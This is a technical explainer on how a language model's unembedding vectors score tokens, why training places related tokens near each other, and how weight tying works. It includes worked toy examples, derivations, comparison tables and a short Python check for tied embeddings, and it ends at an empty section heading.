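# What unembedding vectors encode: token classifiers in language models and their nearest neighbours

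## How an unembedding vector works as a classifier for one token

An unembedding vector is the list of weights a language model uses to score one token as the possible next piece of text. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Nearly all of the network's computation goes into producing one vector of a few thousand numbers, the final hidden state. The last layer then takes the dot product of this vector with each token's unembedding vector to get that token's score. The unembedding vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix, also called the output embedding or the LM head (for "language modelling head").

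Training adjusts each row of the unembedding matrix so that its token scores high in the contexts where it occurs and low elsewhere. The row therefore contains information about how people use the token. Related tokens occur in similar contexts, so their rows tend to be similar, and researchers look up a row's nearest neighbours to learn what a model has learned about a word. How much the neighbours can show depends on what the row does in the model's computation.

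### Tokens and the vocabulary

A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a sequence of bytes. Before the network processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are distinguished by their exact strings. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " run" with a leading space and "run" without one are different tokens. The phrase "to be or not to be" likewise contains two different tokens for "to", because no space precedes the first. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six forms of a single word: lower case, title case and upper case, each with and without the space. They checked the 10,000 most frequent English words against cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer from 2022. It stores 3,784 of those words as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and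 771 of them in all six forms.

A form of a word has its own row in the unembedding matrix only if the tokenizer keeps it whole; otherwise, only its pieces have rows. According to *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), the tokenizers of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 all keep "running" and "Running" whole, but only Gemma 2's keeps "RUNNING" whole. Llama 3's splits it into "RUN" and "NING", and Mistral's splits it into three pieces.

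Each form of a word that has its own vocabulary entry also has its own row, which is trained on that form's occurrences. Land and Meister point out that the rarer form of a common word can be as poorly trained as a truly rare string. *SPARSEUP* (Formal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that uses vocabulary entries as index terms, so "paris" and "Paris", each with and without the space marker, count as four unrelated terms. Merging such variants in the vocabulary of ModernBERT, a text encoder, reduced it from about 50,000 entries to about 34,000.

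### From the final hidden state to a probability

After the network's last block, the model normalises the vector at the current position. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes the usual operation: the model divides the vector by its scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The result is the final hidden state h. Each token i has a row w_i with as many numbers as h, and its score, the logit, is the dot product of the two:

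z_i = w_i · h = w_i1 h_1 + w_i2 h_2 + … + w_id h_d

A token's logit is large when its unembedding vector and the hidden state are long and point the same way, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A model may also add a constant, called a bias, to each token's logit, but current models typically leave it at zero (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026, *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*).

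The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Godey and Artzi (2026) give the standard LM head in this form in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. A larger logit always means a larger probability, so comparing logits is enough to tell which of several candidates is most probable. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) uses this shortcut. A few models adjust the logits before the softmax. Gemma 4, for example, passes them through a flattening curve (a tanh), which preserves their order but changes the probabilities.

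Researchers also apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers and read the result as a distribution over tokens, a technique called the logit lens. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) uses it on Gemma 2 and warns that multiplying by the matrix without normalising first gives incorrect results.

In recent open models, the matrix has roughly 100,000 to 250,000 rows, each a few thousand numbers long. The figures below for Qwen3.5 come from the model cards of Qwen, Alibaba's model team, and those for gpt-oss come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Kadav, Flores and colleagues collected the others in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), mostly from the developers' official configuration files.

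| Model | Rows | Dimensions | Rows per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,208 | 2,560 | 102 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 248,320 | 4,096 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 202,048 | 5,120 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | 7,168 | 18 |

Vocabularies used to be much smaller. Llama 2's had 32,000 entries in 2023. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solar Open Technical Report* that a larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens but needs more parameters, and that this increase hardly matters once a model exceeds 100 billion parameters. Their model's vocabulary has 196,608 entries. In a small model the extra parameters are noticeable. Kadav and colleagues put the unembedding matrix of Qwen3.5-4B at 636 million weights, about 16 per cent of the model's nominal size.

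Qwen's model cards mark the row count as "padded", which means that some rows belong to no real token. The card for the 4B model also describes the output layer as tied to the token embedding, so one matrix both turns tokens into vectors at the input and scores them at the output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) explains that these jobs differ, because an input vector has to be useful to the layers that follow, while an output vector has to distinguish tokens.

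Every model in the table has many times more unembedding vectors than dimensions (last column). At most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so some of the unembedding vectors must overlap. Having more vectors than dimensions also limits which distributions the model can express.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a two-dimensional final hidden state, h = (2, 1).

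| Token | Row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| " run" | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| " runs" | (0.9, 0.5) | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| " table" | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.7 | 0.03 |

The logit of " run" is 1.0 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, and the other two logits are calculated the same way. The exponentials of the three logits are about 9.03, 9.97 and 0.50. Dividing each by their sum, 19.50, gives the probabilities.

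Knowing the row of " run" and the hidden state is enough to compute 2.2, but 2.2 alone says nothing about how likely " run" is. Without " runs" in the vocabulary, the same logit would give " run" a probability of about 0.95. What the rows do fix is the odds between any two tokens. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one divides p_i by p_j, and the logarithm of the ratio is

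log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

The unembedding row for " runs" minus the row for " run" is (−0.1, 0.3). The dot product of this difference with h is 0.1, which is the log-odds of " runs" against " run", so the odds are exp(0.1), or about 1.1 to 1. The row for " run" minus the row for " table" is (1.5, −0.1), which gives log-odds of 2.9 and odds of about 18 to 1.

The boundary between two tokens is where the dot product of the hidden state with the difference of their rows is zero. For " run" and " runs", this is the line h_2 = h_1/3. " runs" scores higher above the line and " run" scores higher below it. Moving the hidden state from (2, 1) to (2, 0.5) crosses the line, and the logits become 2.1 for " run", 2.05 for " runs" and −0.85 for " table".

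Each of the two verb rows can be split into their average, (0.95, 0.35), and a remainder. The average contributes 2.25 to both logits. The remainder for " run" is (0.05, −0.15), which contributes −0.05, and the remainder for " runs" is (−0.05, 0.15), which contributes +0.05. The shared average therefore makes both verb logits much higher than the logit for " table", and the remainders make the logit for " runs" slightly higher than the one for " run".

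The same structure holds for a full vocabulary, but in more dimensions. Ma and Wolfinger show that the rows divide the space of hidden states into regions, one per token, where that token has the highest logit. Flat boundaries separate the regions, so any two tokens are linearly separable. A boundary's position depends on the rows' lengths as well as their directions, because doubling a row doubles its logit. A token's region can also grow or shrink when other rows change, even if its own row stays the same.

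### Why a row has no threshold of its own

Calling a row "a classifier for one token" suggests a detector with a yes-or-no output. A one-versus-rest scheme has one such classifier for each class, with its own weights w and constant b, and it outputs yes when w · h + b is above zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes the simplest case, a network whose output layer projects the last vector onto a single number and accepts the input if that number is positive. For multi-class output, the guide uses one row per symbol, as in a language model.

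A logit of zero is not a meaningful cut-off for a row trained under a softmax, because subtracting any vector a from every row lowers every logit by the same amount, a · h, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kadav and colleagues use this to compress output layers. In Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini, they subtract four times the average row from each of the 200,064 rows, and before compression the predictions stay the same apart from rounding. They conclude that a component common to all rows cannot be identified from the model's probabilities.

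Using an unembedding vector as a yes-or-no classifier for its token requires a threshold from outside the unembedding matrix, because softmax training doesn't set a zero point for the logits. This affects search systems built on language models. In the design that Formal and colleagues start from, the system adds a token to a document's index whenever its logit is positive, which treats each unembedding vector as a detector with a threshold of zero. In RoBERTa-large, an encoder from 2019, the logits are so high that the search model fails to train. Subtracting a constant from every logit first fixes this. The constant is 56 for RoBERTa-large and 15 for ModernBERT, near the 99.9th percentile of each model's logits.

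A classifier trained separately on the hidden state can also use information that the unembedding rows do not capture. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) compares two ways of sorting texts into two classes. The first takes the difference between the logits of two answer tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", and uses zero as the threshold. The second fits a logistic regression, with its own constant, to the hidden state. The regression can shift and rotate the boundary, and it can use directions outside the plane spanned by the "Yes" and "No" rows. A row records which directions of the hidden state raise its token's score, but the hidden state may also contain a good deal of information about the text that no such pair of rows captures.

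### What a row shares with other rows

Interpreting a real row requires separating the part specific to its token from the part it shares with related tokens. This was easy in the two-dimensional, three-token example because the related token was known in advance. A real row has thousands of coordinates and may share one component with the inflections of its word, another with its synonyms and another with every plural verb.

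In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Pythia-70M, a small open research model. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a vector as a short list of recurring directions, or features. They found features that make the model produce "are", "do" or "have" where it would otherwise produce "is", "does" or "has". When they removed the plural features from the hidden states of plural subject nouns, the model switched to singular verbs. The three plural verbs have little in common apart from their grammar. For a single direction in the final hidden state to raise all three above their singular forms, the differences between the plural and singular unembedding vectors must share a component along that direction.

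The usual measure of how much two rows have in common is cosine similarity, the dot product of the rows divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(w_i, w_j) = (w_i · w_j) / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for rows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular rows and −1 for opposite ones. *Representational Capacity* (2026) uses it to compare each token's row with all the others. In the toy model, the cosine is 0.95 between " run" and " runs" and −0.74 between " run" and " table".

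However, this cosine can change without changing the model's predictions. Subtracting the average of the two verb rows, (0.95, 0.35), from all three rows gives (0.05, −0.15) for " run", (−0.05, 0.15) for " runs" and (−1.45, −0.05) for " table". The logits become −0.05, 0.05 and −2.95, and the probabilities are still 0.46, 0.51 and 0.03, but the cosine between " run" and " runs" falls from 0.95 to −1. The boost that the two verbs seemed to share now appears as a large penalty on " table". Neither cosine is the true one, because the toy model makes the same predictions with either set of rows. The cosine between raw rows reflects both components that " run" and " runs" share but " table" lacks, which affect the predictions, and components common to the whole vocabulary, which do not.

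## Why training places related tokens near each other

Training starts from small random numbers, so at first no token has meaningful neighbours. Neighbourhoods form through the updates that each row receives, and those updates follow from the loss that training reduces. At each position in the training text, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With y for that token,

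loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

### What one position does to each row

Increasing the logit z_i raises log Σ_j exp(z_j) at the rate p_i. If token i is the one that came next, it also lowers −z_y at the rate 1. Since z_i = w_i · h, the logit changes with the row at the rate h. Multiplying these rates and adding up over all contexts c in the training text gives the gradient:

gradient for w_i = Σ_c (p_i(c) − 1[y_c = i]) h_c

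Here 1[y_c = i] is 1 if token i follows context c and 0 otherwise. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) derive the same expression for any network that ends in an unembedding matrix.

Gradient descent moves each row a small step against its gradient. Where token i comes next, the step adds a multiple of (1 − p_i) h to its row, and everywhere else it subtracts a multiple of p_i h. Suppose that " runs" came next in the toy model, where h is (2, 1), and that the step size is 0.1:

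| Token | Change | Old row | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| " runs" | +0.049 h | (0.9, 0.5) | (1.00, 0.55) |
| " run" | −0.046 h | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.91, 0.15) |
| " table" | −0.003 h | (−0.5, 0.3) | (−0.51, 0.30) |

This step pushes the two verbs apart, because " run" was the strongest competitor of the correct token. The verbs become similar only over several contexts. Suppose instead that all three rows start out equal, so that each token has probability 1/3, and that " run" and " runs" each follow the same hidden state h once. Each verb gains 2/3 h when it is the correct token and loses 1/3 h when the other verb is, a net change of +1/3 h. The row for " table" loses 1/3 h both times, a total of 2/3 h, so it moves in the opposite direction from the verbs.

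The changes to the rows in each step add up to zero because the probabilities add up to one. Plain gradient descent on this loss therefore never changes the average row, which cannot be determined from the model's probabilities.

### Where a row settles

Training usually includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In its simplest form it adds (λ/2)‖w_i‖² to the average loss for each row, where λ sets the strength of the pull. The row stops moving when the pull and the gradient cancel, which over N contexts means

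λ w_i = (1/N) Σ_{c: y_c = i} h_c − (1/N) Σ_c p_i(c) h_c

A token's settled row is thus proportional to the sum of the hidden states where the token occurred, minus the sum of all hidden states, each weighted by the probability that the model gave the token there. If the predictions matched the token's frequency in every context, the two sums would cancel and weight decay would shrink the row. The row therefore settles where the model still slightly underestimates the token in its typical contexts, and it points towards the hidden states of those contexts.

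Two tokens get similar rows if they occur after similar hidden states and the model also predicts them in similar places.

### Tokens that fit the same contexts

If two tokens occur equally often after every context, swapping their unembedding rows leaves the loss unchanged. With the hidden states held fixed, the loss including weight decay has only one minimum, so swapping the rows at that minimum must give the same matrix, which means the two rows are identical.

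Now let token i be r times as frequent as token j after every context. Their log-odds are then log r everywhere, so the rows have to satisfy

(w_i − w_j) · h = log r

for every hidden state. A bias for each token could supply this constant. Without biases, the model can use a direction along which all hidden states have about the same component. If that component is 10 and token i is twice as frequent, a difference of length 0.07 along that direction is enough, since log 2 is about 0.69. The rest of the two rows can be the same.

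Real words rarely come this close to being interchangeable. The linguist Zellig Harris called words that can replace each other everywhere "free variants" in 1954. He argued that the difference in meaning between two words roughly corresponds to the difference between their contexts. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, turn this idea into a substitutability matrix with one row and one column per word:

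Ω(w, w′) = average over contexts s of p(w | s) p(w′ | s)

An entry in this matrix is large when the same contexts make both words probable. Two words have identical rows exactly when they have the same probability in every context. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best d-dimensional word vectors are, up to an invertible linear map, the matrix's top d eigenvectors, so words with identical rows get the same vector. Their proof uses a substitute loss that replaces log Σ_j exp(z_j) with a quadratic term. Cross-entropy has no such simple formula for the best word vectors.

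Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, keep the cross-entropy loss and weight decay but let training choose each context's hidden state directly, without a network to compute it. They build on *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), which relates the similarity of word vectors to which contexts allow each word. The analysis uses a table with one row per token and one column per context, where an entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. After subtracting each column's mean, a singular value decomposition splits the table into ranked patterns. As weight decay approaches zero, the logits grow without limit and the directions of the unembedding vectors approach a combination of these patterns. In this limit, the directions depend on which tokens can follow each context, but not on how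 often they do. The claim that this table gives the right patterns has been proven only for symmetric cases, though experiments support it more widely.

Researchers had linked word vectors to co-occurrence counts long before large language models. Latent semantic analysis applied the same decomposition to counts of words in documents in 1990. In 2014, as Saunshi and colleagues recount, Levy and Goldberg argued that word2vec, a method for learning word vectors from neighbouring words, implicitly factorises a matrix of pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI measures how much more often a word and a context occur together than they would by chance:

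PMI(i, c) = log [p(i | c) / p(i)]

A language model that predicted every context perfectly would have the logits

z_i(c) = PMI(i, c) + log p(i) + a constant for the context

The softmax cancels the constant, and log p(i) is the frequency offset from the fixed-ratio case. The remaining term is the quantity in Levy and Goldberg's account, except that the context is the whole preceding text instead of a few nearby words.

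### Synonyms, opposites and variants

Members of the same category and opposites also fit many of the same contexts. "The meeting is on" can precede " Monday" or " Tuesday", and "She felt very" can precede " happy" or " sad". Under the derivation, how close the vectors for such a pair are depends on how much of the preceding text the hidden state reflects.

The simplest case is a hidden state that records only the current token. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, show that a simplified transformer begins training in roughly this way. Before any update, every token has the same probability, so the first step gives each token a row that lists how often every other token comes directly before it, minus what a uniform prediction would give. Ignoring that correction, the dot product of two such rows is proportional to

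p(i) p(j) Σ_k p(k precedes i) p(k precedes j)

Im and colleagues call this quantity interchangeability. Cosine similarity removes the frequencies p(i) and p(j) and leaves the overlap between the tokens that precede i and j. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Im and colleagues list "excited", "proud", "sad" and "angry" among the 30 tokens most interchangeable with "happy". Their examples for "wanted" are other past-tense verbs, such as "saw", "asked" and "went". The overlap between preceding tokens groups words by grammatical role and broad type but hardly distinguishes synonyms from opposites.

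A longer context can change the relative odds of opposites. When "This movie is" follows a complete film review, the review's tone affects the ratio between the probabilities of " good" and " bad". Saunshi and colleagues sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative with 79 per cent accuracy, using only the probabilities that a small GPT-2 model gave to one or two words per class. That would be difficult if the model kept positive and negative words in a fixed ratio. The rows of opposites can therefore share a large component for the contexts that fit both words, but they must also differ in a way that responds to tone. The rows for " Monday" and " Tuesday" must differ in a way that responds to the few clues that settle the day, such as a date earlier in the text.

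The immediate contexts of variants of one word hardly overlap. " run" appears within sentences, while "Run", with a capital and no space, usually starts a line or a text. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right form in both places, the difference between their rows has to give log-odds for "Run" over " run" of +6.9 at the start of a line and −6.9 within a sentence. A passage about a race can still make both forms more likely than other words in their respective positions, so training also favours a shared component for the word's content. The same topics also favour inflections such as " run" and " runs", but which one fits depends on the subject of the sentence. The derivation predicts both a shared component and a difference for such pairs, but only measurements on real matrices can show which is larger.

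For several other relations, the derivation gives little reason to expect close rows:

- "Fish" and "pond" occur in the same stories, but one can seldom replace the other. Their rows can share a component for the topic, while their grammatical contexts give them less in common than "fish" and "bird".
- " decide" and " decision" have related meanings but fill different positions in a sentence.
- A word and its translation occur in texts in different languages, so their rows will be close only if the network computes similar hidden states for both languages.

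An ambiguous token has one row for all its senses. The row for " March" combines hidden states from dates and from reports of protests, each in proportion to its frequency. The other months may therefore be farther from " March" than from each other.

### Tests with arithmetic and with text

Yao and Xu tested the link between data and geometry on addition problems, where they knew the statistics exactly. Each problem is a number from 101 to 140 followed by two numbers from 11 to 20, and the model must predict the token for the sum. The tokens are arbitrary and carry no information about the size of the numbers. According to their approximation of the gradient, each answer's row moves towards the average input embedding of the numbers that lead to that answer.

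Neighbouring answers share most of their possible first numbers. The first number must be between 110 and 128 for the answer 150, and between 111 and 129 for 151, so 18 of the 19 possibilities are the same. For 170 it must be between 130 and 140, which overlaps with neither range. After training, the unembedding vectors were arranged in numerical order, and their cosine similarity fell as the difference between the answers grew.

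In another version of the task, the sums wrap around after 140 and continue at 101. The unembedding vectors then formed a ring, with the highest and lowest answers next to each other. This happened even in a linear model, which never learned to solve the wrapped task well. A sensible arrangement of unembedding vectors can therefore reflect the statistics of the training data without showing that the model can use the relation. In the same linear model, the input embeddings of the numbers from 11 to 20 all pointed in nearly the same direction. In the wrapped task, these numbers all have the same distributions of answers and of accompanying numbers, so the statistics that determine a linear model's embeddings do not distinguish them.

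Yao and Xu trained five small models with the Qwen2.5 architecture, each on a different part of the Pile, a large open text collection. For pairs of tokens, they compared the cosine similarity of the unembedding vectors with that of the distributions of tokens that come before each one. The two were correlated in all five models, and models with the Llama 2 architecture gave similar results. The match was closest for the most similar pairs, though Yao and Xu report this in detail only for input embeddings and the distributions of following tokens.

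One of their examples comes from the mathematical exercises in the Pile. The tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" serve as denominators in these exercises and have very similar input embeddings. The token "/e" fits the same spelling pattern but never occurs in the exercises, and its embedding is not similar to the others.

For Qwen2.5-3B, which uses one matrix for input and output, Yao and Xu add the distribution of tokens that precede each token to the distribution of tokens that follow it. The result reproduces the main blocks of similar tokens in the released model and the numerical order of the digits 0 to 9. They used only a sample of general text for this estimate and warn that it may fail for other models, because it depends on the initial weights and the actual training data.

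Im and colleagues compared the output matrix their formula predicts with the one learned by a three-layer model trained on the 3,000 most frequent words of TinyStories. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the two matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. At a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger model from the same family as Pythia-70M, the match between theory and model was strong early in training and then gradually weakened. That comparison covered attention weights and hidden states, so it does not show how long the unembedding matrix follows the simple statistics.

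Zhao and Thrampoulidis grouped words by combining the signs of the five to seven strongest patterns in their table. With 1,000 words and contexts of two to six tokens, the groups were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions, but also included months, numbers and proper names. Single patterns usually had no clear interpretation. Applying the method to GPT-2's unembedding matrix also produced groups related by meaning, which fits the idea that richer contexts separate words more finely.

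### Where the derivation is idealised

The settled-row formula treats the hidden states as given, but the network learns them at the same time. The gradient for a hidden state is

Σ_i (p_i − 1[y = i]) w_i

so each step moves the hidden state towards the row of the token that came next and away from the average of all rows, weighted by their probabilities. Similar rows therefore lead to similar hidden states, which in turn make the rows more similar.

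This matters because most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so two tokens almost never follow exactly the same context. They share contexts only in that the network computes similar hidden states for different texts. Which texts these are depends on the architecture and on what the network has already learned, as well as on the data statistics. Zhao and Thrampoulidis avoid the problem by choosing frequent short contexts and letting the hidden states vary freely. Their theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but current models have fewer.

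Large models are also usually trained with AdamW or a similar optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. These methods scale the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients and apply weight decay separately. A row is then no longer a simple sum of hidden states, and the changes to all rows no longer have to add up to zero, so the average row can drift. Yao and Xu derive their results for plain gradient descent with very small steps, but they trained their models with AdamW and still found the correlation with data statistics.

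The derivation is least reliable for rare tokens. A token that makes up one in a million tokens of text gets only 1,000 positive updates from a billion tokens of training, while every other position pushes its row slightly away from the current hidden state. For a token that never occurs, only the negative sum in the formula remains:

λ w_i = −(1/N) Σ_c p_i(c) h_c

Training pushes all such tokens away from similar averages of the hidden states, so they can become close neighbours without sharing any use. Rare tokens that do occur can also stay close because training has not yet separated them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small model on two frequent and two rare classes. It separated the frequent classes by step 13 and began to recognise the rare ones around step 30, but it confused the rare classes with each other until about step 55.

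## Checking whether the matrix also serves as the input embedding

In a model with tied embeddings, such as Qwen3.5-4B, the unembedding matrix also serves as the input embedding, which turns each token into a vector for the first layer. An untied model has two separate matrices. Before looking up neighbours, one therefore has to know whether the embeddings are tied and, if not, which matrix the vectors come from.

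### What the input role adds to a row

The input role gives a row a different gradient from the one derived above. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, write out both gradients for the current word in a recurrent network, and the input formula extends to every token in a transformer's context. With e_k for the input vector of token k, the gradient at one position is

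gradient for e_k = Jᵀ (Σ_i p_i w_i − w_y)

where J contains the rates at which the final hidden state changes with e_k. If token k is not in the preceding text, the gradient is zero. The term in brackets is the gradient for the hidden state, so each step changes e_k in a way that moves the hidden state towards the row of the token that came next. An input vector thus reflects what tends to follow its token, whereas an unembedding vector reflects what tends to precede it.

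A word's input and unembedding vectors can differ a good deal. " a" and " an" occur after much the same text, so their unembedding vectors can be similar, but their input vectors have to differ because different words follow them. The same adjectives and participles follow " am" and " are", so their input vectors can be similar, but their unembedding vectors have to differ because " am" nearly always comes after " I".

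In a tied model, the input and output gradients both act on the same row for each token. The output gradient affects every row at every position, while the input gradient affects only the rows of tokens in the text. Press and Wolf therefore expected a tied matrix to resemble an untied output matrix more than an untied input matrix.

### How tying became common

According to Press and Wolf, Mnih and Hinton used one matrix for both the input embedding and the unembedding in 2009 without explaining the choice. Two groups argued for this practice, called tying, in 2016. Press and Wolf, one of the two groups, found that tying reduced a large recurrent model from 66 million parameters to 51 million and lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 78.4 to 74.3 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text.

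Tying did not help word2vec, which has no layers between its two matrices. With tied matrices, the logit for a word following itself would be the dot product of its row with itself, which is the row's squared length. Words seldom repeat immediately, so training would shrink every row. The layers of a language model remove this problem by transforming the input vector before it reaches the output matrix.

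Press and Wolf also tested their expectation about the tied matrix by computing the cosine distances between pairs of words in each matrix and correlating the resulting lists. In the large model, the tied matrix had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the untied output matrix and 0.45 with the untied input matrix. The correlation between the two untied matrices was only 0.16.

Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, gave a theoretical argument. They added a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving some probability to words whose input vectors resemble that of the correct word. If a model meets this target exactly, and a high temperature has flattened the distributions, the output matrix W and the input matrix E satisfy

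W = E A

for some square matrix A. The network can absorb A into its earlier layers, which leaves W = E. In a small experiment, Inan and colleagues measured the distance between the spaces that the two matrices span, where 0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular. It was about 0.06 with only the added term and almost 1 with ordinary cross-entropy. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect the two matrices of an untied model to agree when it trains on cross-entropy alone.

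Researchers began to argue for separate input and output matrices with the arrival of transformers. In *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) untied the two matrices in a multilingual text encoder. This raised its average score on XTREME, a set of language-understanding tasks in many languages, from 62.3 to 62.7, but increased its parameter count during pre-training from 177 million to 269 million.

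### Which open models tie

In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 291 open-model repositories and found 101 with tied embeddings and 190 with untied embeddings. The count includes fine-tuned copies, so it does not give the share of independent designs that tie them. The table combines their list with the sizes in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

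| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B, 14B, 32B |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 8B |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B | |
| Phi-4 | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4 |
| OLMo 2 | | 1B, 7B |
| Olmo 3 | | 7B |
| gpt-oss | | 20b, 120b |

The usual reason for tying small models is to save parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the input embedding and unembedding matrices hold about 73 per cent of Pythia-70M's parameters but only about 9 per cent of Pythia-2.8B's. Still, size alone is not a reliable way to tell whether a model is tied. Liu and colleagues list Pythia-14M as untied, while IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B are tied.

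### How to check a particular model

Most open models come with a config.json file, in which the setting tie_word_embeddings is true or false. If the setting is missing, Hugging Face's Transformers library defaults to true. For models without the setting, Liu and colleagues checked the weight files for a separate output matrix and counted the model as tied only if there was none.

Even an explicit setting can be misleading. Ministral-3-3B has two weight-tying settings. The one for the whole model is set to false, and the one for its text component is set to true. The Transformers library read only the first and produced gibberish until this was corrected. SemanticDiff's *Fix lm_head weight tying in Mistral3ForConditionalGeneration* describes the correction.

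The loaded weights provide a second check. In Transformers, the test takes a few lines:

```python
E = model.get_input_embeddings().weight
W = model.get_output_embeddings().weight
print(E.data_ptr() == W.data_ptr())
print(E.shape == W.shape and torch.equal(E, W))
```

The first printed line is true if both names refer to the same place in memory. NVIDIA's *tied weights* documents a similar test that also compares the offset within the stored data. The second line is true if the two matrices contain the same numbers, so it also detects a tied matrix that some program has saved twice.

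A compressed model can fail both tests even though its developer trained a single matrix. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, and SemanticDiff's *Break weight tying when quantizing input embedding* describes an option that separates the matrices so that users can quantise only one. The corresponding rows will still point in almost the same direction. In a model trained with separate matrices, they usually do not. In the untied OLMo-1B, for example, the mean cosine between a token's input and output vectors is 0.012. Running these tests on the developer's original files is safest.

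The opposite error is possible too. According to release notes reproduced by DepScope, newer versions of Transformers tie the weights even when a file contains both matrices. If the configuration and the file disagree, it is best to compare the two stored matrices directly.

### What a tied matrix resembles

Lopardo and colleagues repeated Press and Wolf's comparison on transformers, using three pairs of models, each with one tied and one untied model. The first pair is two OLMo-1B models from the Allen Institute for AI. The second is the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B, and the third is the tied Qwen3-4B and the untied Qwen3-8B.

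Comparing rows directly between separately trained models is uninformative, because each model has its own arbitrary coordinates. The mean cosine between corresponding rows was close to zero for every pair of matrices. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a map from one matrix to the other before measuring the cosine. A rotation preserves all angles between a matrix's rows, while an unrestricted linear map can change them by stretching and skewing the space.

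| Matrices compared | OLMo, rotation | OLMo, linear map | GPT-Neo and Pythia, rotation | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied and untied output | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Tied and untied input | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

In both pairs, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. Fitting a linear map creates some similarity even between unrelated matrices. For random matrices with V rows and d dimensions, the expected cosine after fitting is about √(d/V), which is 0.20 for the OLMo models and 0.26 for the 36,938 tokens that GPT-Neo and Pythia share. All the similarities in the table are well above these baselines, including those between input and output matrices.

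Lopardo and colleagues also compared neighbourhoods more directly by counting, for each token, how many of its ten nearest neighbours in one matrix were also among the ten nearest in the other. This requires no fitted map, so it also works for the Qwen3 models, whose rows have different lengths.

| Matrices compared | OLMo | Qwen3 | GPT-Neo and Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied and untied output | 7.3 of 10 | 7.1 of 10 | 4.1 of 10 |
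| Tied and untied input | 5.0 of 10 | 3.7 of 10 | 3.7 of 10 |
| Untied input and untied output | 4.6 of 10 | 3.7 of 10 | 6.1 of 10 |

The result is clear for OLMo and Qwen3 but weak for GPT-Neo and Pythia. GPT-Neo's tied matrix shares only slightly more neighbours with Pythia's output matrix than with Pythia's input matrix, and Pythia's two matrices have more in common with each other than either has with GPT-Neo's.

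### Why the output role dominates

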